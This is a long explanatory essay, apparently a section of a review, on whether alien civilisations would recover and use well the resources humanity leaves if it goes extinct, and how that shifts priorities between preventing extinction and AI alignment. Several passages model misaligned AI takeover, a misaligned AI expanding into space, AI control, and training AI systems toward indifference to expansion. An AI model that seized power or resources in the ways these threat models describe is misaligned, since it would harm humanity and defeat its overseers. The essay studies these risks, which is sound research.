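William MacAskill argues in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that we should not count on another civilisation to replace ours, because some of the steps that led to a species capable of advanced technology may have been extremely unlikely. The absence of aliens is a reason to suspect that they were.

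The strength of this argument depends on which evolutionary steps were unlikely. If they were the origin of life and the first complex cells, most disasters that killed every human would leave complex cells alive, so evolution would not have to repeat those steps. But if intelligence was a hard step that takes 100 billion years on average, the chance of it evolving again in the next billion years is only about 1 per cent. A study in Riché's review, by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2021), includes intelligence among four transitions that might have been hard, along with the origin of life, complex cells and sexual reproduction.

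The value of r also depends on the cause of extinction, so it would be a mistake to apply one value to every danger. A virus that killed only humans would leave the other apes alive, while a disaster that killed all large animals would set evolution back much further.

### Resources that decay while they wait

Other civilisations might arrive billions of years after humanity would have, and some of the resources might be gone by then. Riché uses one of Cook's sample worlds to guess that the delay could be anything from zero to 40 billion years or more. He then divides the possibilities:

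- There is a 50 per cent chance that most usable energy is in dark energy, dark matter or free gas, which he expects to decay slowly or not at all.
- There is a 20 per cent chance that it is in stars but a second civilisation from Earth collects it after a short delay.
- There is a 30 per cent chance that it is in stars and others collect it much later, after losing about 20 per cent.

The average loss is 0.3 × 20, or 6 per cent, which lowers the recovered share from 84 to about 79 per cent.

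Riché calls these guesses speculative. The 20 per cent loss comes from dividing an average delay of 20 billion years by the 100-billion-year life of an orange dwarf, a star somewhat smaller than the Sun. For red dwarfs, the loss would be only about 2 per cent. Stars like the Sun last about 10 billion years, so many would burn out before anyone else arrived, though some would do so before even humanity's own probes reached them. If a 20 per cent loss were certain, the recovered share would be 67 per cent.

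However, nobody knows how a civilisation could use dark energy, and half of his probability depends partly on that being possible. He adds that the loss would be much smaller if we gave larger futures more weight, because futures with usable dark energy and dark matter contain far more resources and would again dominate the estimate.

His two corrections are also inconsistent. Within the cases where stars matter most, he assigns 20 of the 50 percentage points to a second civilisation from Earth, which implies a 40 per cent chance that one appears. He uses this chance to reduce the loss from decay, but he doesn't add the territory that the second civilisation would recover. On his own guesses, adding that territory raises the estimate from 84 per cent to about 90, and a 6 per cent loss then lowers it to about 85.

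Some researchers have suggested that waiting could make resources more useful. Erasing information takes less energy in a colder universe, so a civilisation that saved its resources for the far future might perform about 10³⁰ times as many operations as it could today. Critics reply that a civilisation need not wait, because it can already dispose of the entropy its computers produce in vast reservoirs that are not yet in equilibrium. If the critics are right, late arrivals gain nothing to offset the decay.

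### When more uncertainty raises the figure

Riché argues that greater uncertainty about alien life raises the estimated share that others would recover, provided the uncertainty is spread evenly over a wide range of densities of civilisations, including one per reachable universe. This is Riché's answer to the objection that nobody knows enough about alien life to justify any of these numbers.

This works best for someone who starts out nearly sure that the universe is empty. If the nearly empty one of the three invented worlds has a probability of 99.99 per cent, and the other two split the rest equally, the average recovered share, counting exact copies, is 3 per cent. It rises to 70 per cent if all three worlds become equally likely, because the moderate world has 2,000 times as many civilisations as the nearly empty one.

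The reply is weaker for someone who starts out thinking the moderate world is by far the most likely. The next table shows what happens when a person who gave that world a probability of 98 per cent, and the other two 1 per cent each, comes to think all three are equally likely.

| Who counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No copies | 68% | 20% |
| Exact copies | 70% | 70% |
| Approximate copies | 70% | 87% |

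With no copies, more uncertainty lowers the figure, because Earth has the most to gain in the nearly empty world. More uncertainty makes no difference here if there are exact copies, since neither extreme world gets much weight. The reply therefore cannot persuade someone who rejects both SIA and EDT. Even for those who accept one of them, it doesn't explain why 84 per cent should be a better estimate than 64. Finnveden's prior covers more powers of ten than Cook's, yet it produced the lower figure.

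## 2015–2026: whether other civilisations would use the resources as well

A galaxy that others recover makes up for our absence only if they use it well. Finnveden's formula accounts for this with the variable *a*, the value of each unit of space that others control.

The estimates of the recovered share are based on several simulations, but nothing comparable exists for a. Riché complained in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* that earlier work had barely addressed this half of the problem.

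### Whether humans are unusually kind

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, gave two reasons to think that humans are more empathetic than the average civilisation. (The Center on Long-Term Risk published the essay in 2015, and Tomasik last revised it in 2019.) One reason is that humans seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, probably because they care for their young and trade with each other. He admitted that any technologically advanced civilisation would presumably share some of these causes.

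Tomasik's other reason is that upbringing and biology make us agree with our own society's morals more than with a random society's. An alien could say the same, so this doesn't show that humans are kinder by any neutral standard, but it matters to somebody who wants the future to go well by human standards. He also warns that our descendants would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are the minds most likely to suffer in ways we recognise.

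He then asked when expansion from Earth would reduce total suffering. Suppose that expansion guided by human values causes half a unit of suffering and alien expansion causes one unit. Expansion from Earth then reduces expected suffering if the chance that aliens would settle the region in our absence is above 50 per cent.

But human values may not stay in control. If there is an even chance that competition or a rogue AI takes over Earth's expansion and causes a full unit of suffering, the expected harm rises to 0.75 and P must be above 75 per cent. Aliens could lose control in the same way. If humans and aliens each have an even chance of losing control, and a rogue AI causes h units of suffering, P must be above (h + 0.5)/(h + 1). This threshold is 50 per cent for a harmless AI (h = 0), 75 per cent when h is 1 and 83 per cent when h is 2.

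Tomasik thought it hard to be more than 75 per cent confident that aliens would come. If harm is proportional to territory, the recovered share can be used as P, and later estimates of that share fall on either side of 75 per cent. With Tomasik's illustrative numbers and h at 1, a person who wants to minimise suffering should favour expansion from Earth if Riché's estimate of 84 per cent is right, and oppose it if Finnveden's estimate of 64 per cent is right.

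### Whether our values are closer to our descendants'

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered *reflected preferences*, the preferences people would have after ideal reflection, rather than present behaviour. They think these preferences probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain. If so, ours should overlap more with our descendants' than with aliens', and we should prefer that our descendants settle space rather than aliens.

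They expect other agents to share our preferences or to care about unrelated things, but seldom to want the opposite of what we want. An AI that maximises paperclips, for example, would not particularly want to prevent happy lives.

The consequences differ for optimists and pessimists about the human future. The table applies the formula to invented numbers. In this example, Earth's future and the future that other civilisations would create each contain 100 units of good and bad combined, and there is an even chance that others come if humanity dies out.

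| Net value of Earth's future | Others' ratio of good to bad, compared with ours | Net value of others' future | Value of preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 80% | +9 | +15 |
| +20 | 50% | −14 | +27 |
| −20 | 80% | −30 | −5 |
| −20 | 50% | −50 | +5 |

If no other civilisation ever came, preventing extinction would be worth +20 to the optimist and −20 to the pessimist. Expecting others to come always makes the pessimist less hostile to human survival, because the alternative is worse still. It can make the optimist value preventing extinction less or more, depending on whether the others' future is better or worse than nothing.

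Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that alien values might be so foreign that aliens would produce little we consider good or bad. If the others in the bottom row created only a tenth as much good and bad, the pessimist's figure would be −17.5, almost the same as with no aliens.

Several people who read a draft said they imagined that their preferences, after reflection, would not depend on anything specifically human. The argument doesn't apply to those readers, since an alien who reflected well enough might reach the same conclusions.

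Anthony DiGiovanni disputed the argument in 2021 from the pessimist's side. Finnveden's formula implied that, with a recovered share of 84 per cent, someone who expects human expansion to do harm should welcome it only if aliens would be more than 1.19 times as bad. DiGiovanni saw no robust evidence that aliens would be even that much worse, because we have observed only one species capable of settling space, and its record gives mixed evidence.

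People have gradually extended moral concern from their own tribe to other humans and, to some extent, to animals. They have also built factory farms, committed genocide and shown a degree of planned aggression unique among primates. All of this evidence comes from one civilisation, so it doesn't establish whether others would behave better or worse. Factory farming, for example, might be usual for species that gain power over other animals, or it might be a peculiarly human failing.

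The origin of impartial concern matters more. If it grows out of co-operation and rational reflection, aliens who needed both to build a civilisation should have about as much of it as we do. If it is an accident of particular human cultures, they may have none. But DiGiovanni notes that those cultures may themselves have arisen from economic conditions that other civilisations would also face.

### What expansion selects for

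In his 2023 exchange with Ord, MacAskill allowed that aliens might create about as much value as humanity would. Ord answered that we are more likely to be alone, but did not address how much value any aliens would create.

Buhler (2023), in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, called for research on that second question and said that, as far as he knew, nobody was working on it. He thinks it is no harder than modelling how civilisations spread, because we only need to know the values of aliens that expand, and expansion favours some values over others.

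A commenter replied that a future superintelligence will be much better than we are at inferring what aliens value. That is a good reason to leave first contact to it, but it doesn't help with decisions about extinction, which people have to make before any such system exists.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose argument Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss, thinks long-run competition selects for patience, not selfishness. A patient altruist will gather and defend resources first and do good with them later, so it competes much as a selfish rival would. Carl Shulman added that altruists would be only very slightly disadvantaged in a race across space. Tomasik accepted the logic but was doubtful, since humane values have only mild control over the world today.

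DiGiovanni's objection is stronger. Patience is compatible with any long-term goal, and a machine that wants paperclips in a billion years is as patient as a morally good agent. Selection of this kind might make expanding civilisations behave alike while they spread, but we can infer little from it about what they do with the galaxies afterwards, which is what a depends on.

### Riché's case for similarity

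Riché starts from the opposite presumption. Under the *mediocrity principle*, we should treat humanity as a typical civilisation until we have evidence that it is not. The expected value per unit of resources is then the same for humanity as for any other civilisation.

He supports this with a series of contests that each leave few survivors. He is interested only in the people who most influence what an expanding civilisation becomes, and gives more weight to civilisations that end up with more territory.

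| Competitors | Likely winners, according to Riché |
|---|---|
| Kinds of chemistry | Carbon-based life in water |
| Habitats | Planets that stay habitable, with some instability, for billions of years |
| Species | Social, large-brained land animals that learn from each other |
| Regions | Places with large populations, energy and easy transport |
| States | Countries that value science and economic freedom |
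| Companies | Large sellers of digital products |
| Individuals | Rich, highly intelligent people in technology and politics, many of them seeking power or status |

For example, forms of life based on different kinds of chemistry could differ by many powers of ten in how fast they produce civilisations, so the fastest form is probably far ahead of the next. Its civilisations fill space first, leaving little for those of slower forms.

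Riché adds that evolution may often reach the same solutions. Biologists know of five ways co-operation can evolve, including help for relatives and the value of a good reputation, and all five could work on other planets. Any large society must also deal with people who benefit from common projects without contributing, and with agents who cheat those they work for, and norms of fairness and honesty help with both. Civilisations that co-operate badly may also destroy themselves before they expand, though he expects this filter to be weaker than the contests.

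He calls much of this speculative and says he has set out only the case in favour. The later contests draw on a single history, and the last two describe Earth in the 2020s. The contests also narrow the range of abilities much more than the range of aims. Two civilisations could both be led by ambitious engineers and still want very different things. Norms of fairness among partners protect only those with something to offer. Humans have all five kinds of co-operation and still keep billions of animals in factory farms. Most of the minds in an expanding civilisation might be powerless, for example if it runs vast numbers of simulations, and their treatment could then depend on something that none of these mechanisms selects for.

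Riché mainly argues that we know so little about how a civilisation's character affects its distant future that even real differences between aliens and us should barely change our expectations. He doesn't claim that aliens would share our values.

Suppose a typical civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise creates nothing, so its expected value is 10. If humanity's apparent kindness raises our chance to 11 per cent, an alien civilisation's expected value is 91 per cent of ours. If it raises our chance to 20 per cent, the alien civilisation's expected value is half of ours. The outcomes for aliens are equally uncertain in both cases. The expected values are close when we know little about whether kindness today makes a good future more likely, so a person who has some evidence about that link can reasonably expect a larger gap.

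Riché guesses that other civilisations would create 95 to 99 per cent as much value per unit of resources as ours, with much wider intervals around that guess. If they recovered 84 per cent of the resources, they would make up for 80 to 83 per cent of the loss from human extinction.

For somebody who maximises expected value, the correct comparison is between the average value humans would create and the average value aliens would create. A wide interval matters only if it changes those averages. Averaging the ratio between the two values can mislead. Suppose it is equally likely that humans create 2 units and aliens 1, or humans 1 and aliens 2. Each creates 1.5 on average, so they are equally good. But the average ratio of aliens to humans is (0.5 + 2)/2, or 1.25, which makes aliens look 25 per cent better. Averaging the opposite ratio makes humans look 25 per cent better.

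### Whether the power to steer makes us special

In March 2025, Riché put his hypotheses to other researchers in a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). Tyler John, a philosopher and AI researcher who advises philanthropists, found it plausible that other civilisations would take most of the resources, provided there are any within reach, but implausible that they would use them about as well as humans. He argued that he has some control over what humans do, and so can push towards the futures he judges best, but has none over aliens. He added that the best futures are far better than middling ones.

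Riché replied that similarity concerns the expected value of a civilisation, regardless of how much difference any one person can make to it. John denied that he had misunderstood. He said that the human future could go many ways and that he could influence which way it went.

Being able to steer does not by itself raise the expected value of the human future. Suppose that future is worth 10 by default, reformers could raise its value to 12, and their opponents could lower it to 8. If each side is equally likely to win, the average is still 10, and it rises only if the reformers are more likely to win. Aliens have reformers too, and the average for a typical civilisation already includes their successes and failures. So John needs a further premise, either that humanity will steer better than most civilisations do or that only humans would steer towards the right things.

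If humanity would use the resources even slightly better than another civilisation, preventing human extinction becomes much more valuable. With a recovered share of 84 per cent and both civilisations worth 10, preventing extinction adds 10 − 8.4, or 1.6. If humanity is worth 12 and the other civilisation is still worth 10, it adds 3.6. The 20 per cent advantage more than doubles the value of survival because the two outcomes were close in value without it.

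MacAskill raised a related problem about what value to assign to alien civilisations. Suppose Earth's civilisation has value V, which we could raise to V+ or lower to V− if everyone worked on it. Assigning V to aliens seemed arbitrary to him, and he preferred to ask whether our prospects are better or worse than those of a civilisation drawn at random. He was sympathetic to something like mediocrity. He had long counted other civilisations as a reason to favour improving the future over preventing extinction, though he thought they would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most.

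Riché answered that the choice hardly matters if V, V+ and V− differ by less than 1 per cent. He added that larger differences might appear only when we are much surer of our effects, for example if we were choosing the values of the first superintelligence. This reply weakens his argument considerably, because the argument is supposed to favour work on alignment, and that work would also achieve very little if humanity's combined efforts could change the value of its future by less than 1 per cent.

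John also asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting other civilisations take over. Riché said it would not, because a typical alien civilisation has some chance of aligning its AI with good values, whereas with a misaligned AI, alignment has by definition already failed. He considers releasing one strongly negative.

### How much better the best futures are

John had defended his claim about the best futures in an earlier essay by arguing that a few of the things humans want to create may be many orders of magnitude more valuable than the rest. The neurons of one human brain could instead make about 430 rat brains, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the human arrangement were the best possible use of matter. Advanced technology will offer far more options, and most people will probably not wish for the best ones. Humanity might then achieve as little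 as 10⁻²⁰ of its potential value.

If most of the possible value lies in a few ways of using resources, and almost every civilisation misses them, then the average value achieved is low for humans as well as aliens. This doesn't settle the ratio between the two averages, which depends on who is more likely to aim for those uses.

Suppose one human in a million wants the best thing and receives a millionth of Earth's resources to pursue it. If one alien in a million also wants it, the two civilisations are equally valuable. If only one alien in a trillion does, aliens are worth a millionth as much per galaxy, and the resources they recover offset almost none of the loss. With a steep distribution, small differences in values can therefore make one civilisation worth far more than another.

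Bargaining could help a minority like this. John cites a story by MacAskill in which humanity divides the stars equally among its members, who then trade. Environmentalists buy the few systems with habitable planets, while patient utilitarians take many distant stars, and both groups get most of what they want. John doesn't expect this to happen by default.

If value has an upper limit, good and middling futures differ less. MacAskill suggested in the symposium that a flourishing society confined to the solar system would then be more than halfway to that limit, in which case many alien civilisations could come close to it too. But extra galaxies would then add little value, whoever used them, and the recovered share would matter much less.

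*Beyond Existential Risk* addressed both ideas in 2026. It argues that neither a limit on value nor the great superiority of the best uses of resources shows that futures must be either extremely good or comparatively worthless. On this view, an alien future could be worth a substantial fraction of ours.

### Whether advanced minds come to agree

One commenter on the forum argued, against those who expect humans to do better, that humans and aliens would be about equally good. If there are moral truths, as there are mathematical truths, aliens are as likely as we are to discover them. If values are arbitrary, our own descendants are very unlikely to keep anything like our present values for billions of years.

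Both halves of this argument are uncertain. Tomasik doubts that moral truths exist, and asks why a superintelligence that knew them should care about them. Many brilliant people, for example, know how much suffering meat causes and still eat it.

John similarly argues that an objective morality would make agreement possible without making it likely, and considers the main theories on which morality is objective. On one, moral facts have no causal power, so nothing draws anyone towards them. On another, we detect moral facts through capacities such as empathy, which an alien or an AI may lack. On a third, anyone who reasons in a certain way must reach certain moral conclusions, but an alien mind might not reason in that way.

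The other half of the dilemma assumes that values keep drifting, but powerful AI might fix them early. MacAskill said in Tremlett's symposium that this lock-in is considerably more likely this century than extinction, partly because AI could enforce institutions permanently. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. If lock-in does happen soon, our descendants could carry recognisably human values, good or bad, across billions of light years, and aliens could do the same with theirs.

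Mogensen also suspected that evolution tends not to produce repeatedly a technological culture that builds on itself, as ours does. This would make a successor species on Earth less likely, but it is weaker evidence against Riché's similarity argument, because any civilisation that expands must have developed such a culture, however rare that is.

The 2026 objection to Bostrom's cosmic host is that the convergence of advanced minds is poorly supported. This applies only partly to Riché, because he relies on our ignorance as well as on convergence.

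### If the future contains more bad than good

Tomasik estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving happiness out of the count. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run far more minds, and total suffering would probably rise unless very few of them suffered. He nonetheless advised people who share his priorities to bargain with supporters of expansion for safeguards instead of trying to stop expansion.

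DiGiovanni argues that the danger is greater if good things are complicated and bad things are simple. A good life may need freedom, friendship, knowledge and pleasure together, while intense pain is enough to make a life terrible. A civilisation indifferent to our values would rarely produce the whole combination by accident, but it could easily produce pain. On this view, a could be negative even if aliens have no ill will. For anyone who expects the human future to be good, recovered resources would then be a reason to prevent extinction.

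John was partly drawn to this view himself. In the symposium, he said that maximising pleasure seems "meh" to him while maximising suffering sounds awful, and he worried that the extremes contain most of what matters.

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who sees no benefit in creating happy people for their own sake, raised the possibility that our descendants might replace aliens, help them or harm them. MacAskill responded that almost anything we do changes who is later born on Earth, so we can hardly benefit particular future people here. But our actions don't change who the aliens are, so leaving resources for them could benefit particular individuals. That applies only to aliens who would exist anyway. Most of the aliens who would live in the extra galaxies would never be born if Earth's civilisation took those galaxies first, and on St Jules's view they would lose nothing by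 that.

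## 2025–2026: choosing between preventing extinction and improving alignment

In March 2025 Riché combined his guesses about how much other civilisations would recover, and how well they would use it, into a simple model of priorities. An aligned expansion from Earth is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth nothing. S is the chance that a civilisation expands from Earth, and A|S (read "A given S") is the chance that it is aligned if it does. C is the value that others would create if nothing expanded from Earth. The expected value of the future is

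U = S × A|S + (1 − S) × C

Riché sets C equal to A|S × R, where R is the value of the future if nothing expands from Earth, divided by its expected value if something does. He puts R at about 0.75 by multiplying 0.84, the share of resources that others would recover, by 0.90, a cautious version of his guess about how well they would use them.

Collecting the terms in S gives U = C + S × (A|S − C), so each unit added to S raises U by A|S − C, which equals A|S × (1 − R). Finnveden's 2019 formula makes the same comparison with different symbols.

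To put alignment on the same scale, Riché holds S fixed and raises the overall chance of an aligned expansion, S × A|S. Each percentage point shifts probability from a misaligned expansion, worth 0, to an aligned one, worth 1, so the gain from alignment is 1 whatever R is.

### The break-even point

In Riché's optimistic case, alignment has an even chance of success, and success always leads to expansion. If alignment fails, there is an even chance that something expands anyway. S is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and A|S is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

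Raising S is worth 0.67 per unit if others would recover nothing (R = 0), and 0.67 × 0.25, or 0.17, if R is 0.75. Preventing extinction therefore beats improving alignment only if the same effort would move S by more than 1.5 times as many percentage points as it would move alignment in the first case (1/0.67), and by more than 6 times as many in the second (1/0.17).

In the pessimistic case, alignment has a 1 per cent chance of success. S is 0.505 and A|S is about 0.02, so raising S is worth 0.02 per unit without other civilisations and 0.005 with them. Survival is worth little here because nearly everything that expands is misaligned. The break-even points are about 50 without other civilisations and 200 with them.

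The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of the recovered share. It keeps Riché's value of 0.90 for how well others would use the resources and, in the last row, his rounding of R to 0.75.

| Recovered share | R | Break-even, optimistic | Break-even, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a late, isolated start) | 0 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 1% (upper limit without copies, Finnveden's prior) | 0.01 | 1.5 | 51 |
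| 50% (upper limit without copies, Cook's prior) | 0.45 | 2.7 | 92 |
| 64% (Finnveden's average) | 0.58 | 3.5 | 119 |
| 84% (Riché's best guess) | 0.75 | 6 | 202 |

The top row is for a latecomer whose territory nobody else would ever reach, so R is zero however kind the aliens are. Humanity probably isn't in that position. But on Finnveden's prior, somebody who rejects both SIA and EDT is close to that row, so other civilisations barely affect that person's choice.

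Riché thinks the change would matter to donors. By his count, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave 18.4 per cent of its 2024 grant money to work on risks from advanced AI and 4.0 per cent to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, the kind of work whose long-term value falls by three-quarters under his estimate.

### Keeping a misaligned AI at home

A third option, which makes sense only if there are other civilisations, is to try to make a misaligned AI less likely to expand. Riché treats this as one goal of "Plan B" work, which aims to improve what happens after alignment has failed.

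Each percentage point of success with the third option replaces a misaligned expansion, worth 0, with no expansion, worth C. This change gains nothing if R is zero. With R at 0.75, C is 0.5 in the optimistic case, so the third option is worth half as much per point as alignment and three times as much as preventing extinction. The third option is worth R/(1 − R) times as much per point as preventing extinction, so it is worth more whenever R is above one half.

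This all depends on others using the space well. C is zero again if they would create nothing of value, and negative if they would fill the space with suffering. In the negative case, an AI that built something harmless and kept them out would be doing good. The commenter on *Announcing* who ranked an AI takeover below the destruction of all life on Earth put the chance that aliens could colonise most of the region at about 50 per cent.

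Riché gives some reasons why a misaligned AI might not expand. It is easier for an AI to destroy humanity than to do so and survive afterwards. AI will probably automate intellectual work before manual work, so an early system might be able to kill everyone before it could keep its own power stations running. Developers may also train AI systems not to care about their own survival or the distant future, and some of that training might persist even if the rest failed.

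To act on this, he suggests that developers could first train a system towards the values they would want a misaligned AI to have, such as indifference to settling space. If the system turned out to accept correction, they could then give it the values they want an aligned AI to have. But as Finnveden has pointed out, if an AI has taken over, its developers evidently had little control over its values, so their training is weak evidence about what it wants. Even if the plan left distant galaxies to other civilisations, it would not help the people such an AI killed.

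### Diminishing returns

The effort needed to raise a probability by one percentage point depends on the starting probability. Riché's preferred version of the model assumes that a given effort multiplies the *odds* of success by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds raises a 50 per cent chance to 67 per cent, but a 1 per cent chance only to about 2 per cent. For small efforts, the change in a probability p is proportional to p(1 − p).

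The table gives his results, with improving alignment set at 100 in each column. The last row splits effort equally between raising S and raising A|S, which is how he describes most AI safety work so far.

| Effort | Optimistic, R = 0 | Optimistic, R = 0.75 | Pessimistic, R = 0 | Pessimistic, R = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 56 | 14 | 26 | 6 |
| Limiting expansion by misaligned AI | 0 | 56 | 0 | 19 |
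| Improving alignment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Raising both chances | 78 | 57 | 63 | 53 |

These numbers favour alignment slightly too much. Improving the odds of alignment helps only if something expands, so the gain should be multiplied by S. Riché divided S out to get his scale of 1 and did not restore it when he added diminishing returns. Similarly, limiting a misaligned AI helps only if alignment fails. With both corrections, preventing extinction scores 75 and 19 in the optimistic case and about 50 and 13 in the pessimistic one. Limiting expansion by misaligned AI scores 37.5 in both cases when R is 0.75, and his ranking at that value does not change.

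The corrected break-even point also has a simple form:

(1 − A|S) ÷ [(1 − S) × (1 − R)]

It compares the room left for improving alignment with the room left for raising S, then divides by the share of value that only Earth's civilisation would add. With R at 0.75, it gives 5.3 in the optimistic case and 7.9 in the pessimistic one. The figure of 202 came mostly from assuming that raising alignment by a percentage point is as easy at 2 per cent as at 50.

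The formula is very sensitive to S, though. Riché's two cases imply a 25 and a 49.5 per cent chance that nothing ever expands from Earth. One participant in the forum's debate that March put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1 per cent. If S were 0.99 and two-thirds of expansions were aligned, preventing extinction would have to be 33 times as tractable as alignment even with no aliens, and 133 times with R at 0.75. Someone with that view could therefore largely settle the question without considering other civilisations.

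### Assumptions that could change the answer

Riché gives a misaligned future no value, as a middle position between researchers who think a misaligned superintelligence might do some good and those who expect harm. Suppose instead that a misaligned future is worth m, and that other civilisations still create 75 per cent of the average value of an expansion from Earth. The table uses his optimistic case without diminishing returns.

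| Value of a misaligned future (m) | Preventing extinction | Improving alignment | Limiting a misaligned AI | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.50 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 12 |

The value of preventing extinction hardly changes, but the other two columns change a good deal because both kinds of work are aimed specifically at misaligned futures.

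He also holds C fixed when alignment on Earth improves. This is consistent if our choices correlate only with those of exact copies, who live too far away to recover our galaxies. If our choices also correlate with those of neighbouring civilisations, good alignment work here is evidence of good alignment work there, and C should rise too. At the extreme, if the neighbours' alignment moves exactly in step with ours, the gain from alignment rises from 1 to 1.25 in the optimistic case and to about 1.7 in the pessimistic one.

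A more serious problem is that C is tied to humanity's prospects. In the pessimistic case, aliens are nearly as bad at alignment as we are. That makes sense if alignment is very hard for any civilisation. But someone might give a typical civilisation an even chance and still be pessimistic about humanity, perhaps because AI companies are racing each other. C would then be 0.84 × 0.5, or 0.42, against an A|S of 0.02, and preventing extinction would be worth −0.40 per unit. Riché accepts that R can exceed 1 for someone who thinks humanity is unusually bad at alignment.

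The same arithmetic applies to individual projects that prevent extinction. A|S is an average over all the futures in which something expands, whereas a particular project saves particular worlds. If those worlds are less than R times as good as the average, saving them lowers U. In the optimistic case, they would need at least a 50 per cent chance of alignment. Riché worries about this for AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. Some of the disasters it prevents would involve early, weak systems that could destroy humanity but not settle space. If control only kept humanity going until a stronger misaligned system took over, other civilisations would lose the galaxies as well. He thinks it possible but unlikely that this makes the value of control negative.

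Another assumption is that effort has to be divided. In the row for raising both chances, half the work goes to each. But if a single project could raise both by a percentage point with the effort needed to raise one, its value would be close to the sum of the two gains, and it would beat a project that raised only one. How common such projects are is an empirical question and was one of the main disagreements in the wider debate.

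### The Debate Week

The Effective Altruism Forum held its Existential Choices Debate Week from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that the next available donor or worker would do more good by reducing the chance of our extinction than by raising the value of futures where we survive. *Best of*, the organisers' selection from the week, presents the final vote as a picture. The reasons people gave are more useful than the vote, since a poll of self-selected participants would be weak evidence of who was right.

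Many of those who favoured preventing extinction did so because they doubted that anyone knows how to improve the distant future. In the *Discussion Thread*, one voter accepted that raising the future from 98 to 99 per cent of its possible value is as good as raising it from 0 to 1 per cent, but thought extinction was one of the few things whose effects would last. Another appealed to moral uncertainty, arguing that visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, while most moral views recommend avoiding extinction.

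On the other side, several voters weren't confident that the future would be good. One wrote that its expected value could be very bad if people treat digital minds the way they now treat livestock. Voters mentioned aliens only occasionally. One listed their arrival among the possible downsides of extinction but had no idea whether their values would be better or worse than ours.

The definition of extinction as the end of *all* intelligent life from Earth caused trouble throughout the debate. On the forum's page for the event, *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), MacAskill pointed out that this definition counted most AI safety work as improving the future, even for people whose main aim was to stop a superintelligence from killing every human. He expected few people who understood the question to vote yes.

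At least one voter deliberately ignored the definition. The organiser then considered amending it to count a takeover by an AI without consciousness or moral value as extinction. Like maxipok, the amendment would have grouped extinction with an outcome that can keep other civilisations from reaching resources.

In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva objected to the whole exercise, arguing that few projects differ predictably in which of the two aims they serve, and that trading them off in public would mostly make the community look out of touch. The organiser answered that Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, would probably disagree with the first claim. Another contributor to the event's page wrote that some activities do improve the future without much affecting the risk of extinction, but that work that serves both aims seemed to offer more leverage.

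David Manheim argued in a post that week that improving the long-term future is much less tractable than reducing existential risk, because trajectories are complex and there is little evidence about what works. Riché replied that improving alignment and AI governance are ways to improve the long-term future, and that they overlap heavily with work to prevent extinction. He noted that some critics called the two kinds of work the same while others said one was far more tractable, which can't both be true. His reply is fair, but it doesn't cover projects such as protective equipment for a pandemic, which have no obvious counterpart in alignment work and whose value his model cuts most.

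### "Better Futures"

In August 2025 Forethought released "Better Futures", a series of essays by MacAskill and colleagues. Their case for improving the future would hold even if humanity were the only civilisation. *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) splits the value of the future into the chance that we survive this century and the value of the future if we do, as a percentage of the best we could feasibly achieve. MacAskill calls the second factor *flourishing*.

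Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and flourishing is at 10 per cent, which he says is close to his own view. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Raising flourishing to 100 per cent would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much as removing all risk to survival. With survival at 95 per cent and flourishing at 5 per cent, the ratio is 361 instead of 36.

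Forethought's definition of "survival" differs from that of S in Riché's model. Forethought counts a takeover by a worthless AI as a failure to survive, alongside extinction, so preventing such a takeover counts as improving survival for Forethought but as improving alignment for Riché. Someone who agrees with both could therefore seem to prioritise survival under one definition and alignment under the other.

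In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell judge it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out. They think there is perhaps about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. If both chances are one half and independent, others would recover about three-quarters of the resources in expectation after a disaster that killed only humans. This is close to Riché's R, although MacAskill and Trammell's estimates are intuitive and don't count copies.

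Their formula for flourishing with aliens is

F = (f − fA/2)/(f\* − fA/2)

Here f is the expected value of our future before allowing for aliens, f\* is the value of the best feasible future, and A is the fraction of our resources that aliens would use in our absence. They assume that we and the aliens would split contested resources evenly and use them equally well. If f is 10, f\* is 100 and A is one half, flourishing drops from 10 to 7.7 per cent, and the ratio rises from 36 to 48.

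The formula subtracts the half of the contested resources that aliens lose to us, but seems to omit the half that we lose to them. Subtracting both gives a flourishing of 6.9 per cent and a ratio of 54. Either way, including aliens strengthens the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

They also create a problem for the definition of survival. If aliens would have used the galaxies well, a worthless AI that takes them does enormous harm, so its future is no longer worth about zero. Strictly, that future would then count as survival with terrible flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell don't want to strengthen their case merely by relabelling work against AI takeover, so when they compare flourishing with that work, they measure value from a different baseline, a universe in which the worthless AI has already spread. In a footnote to the *Supplement*, they acknowledge that the division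 was already unintuitive but say they couldn't think of a better one. Some takeovers and coups count as failures to survive, and others as poor flourishing.

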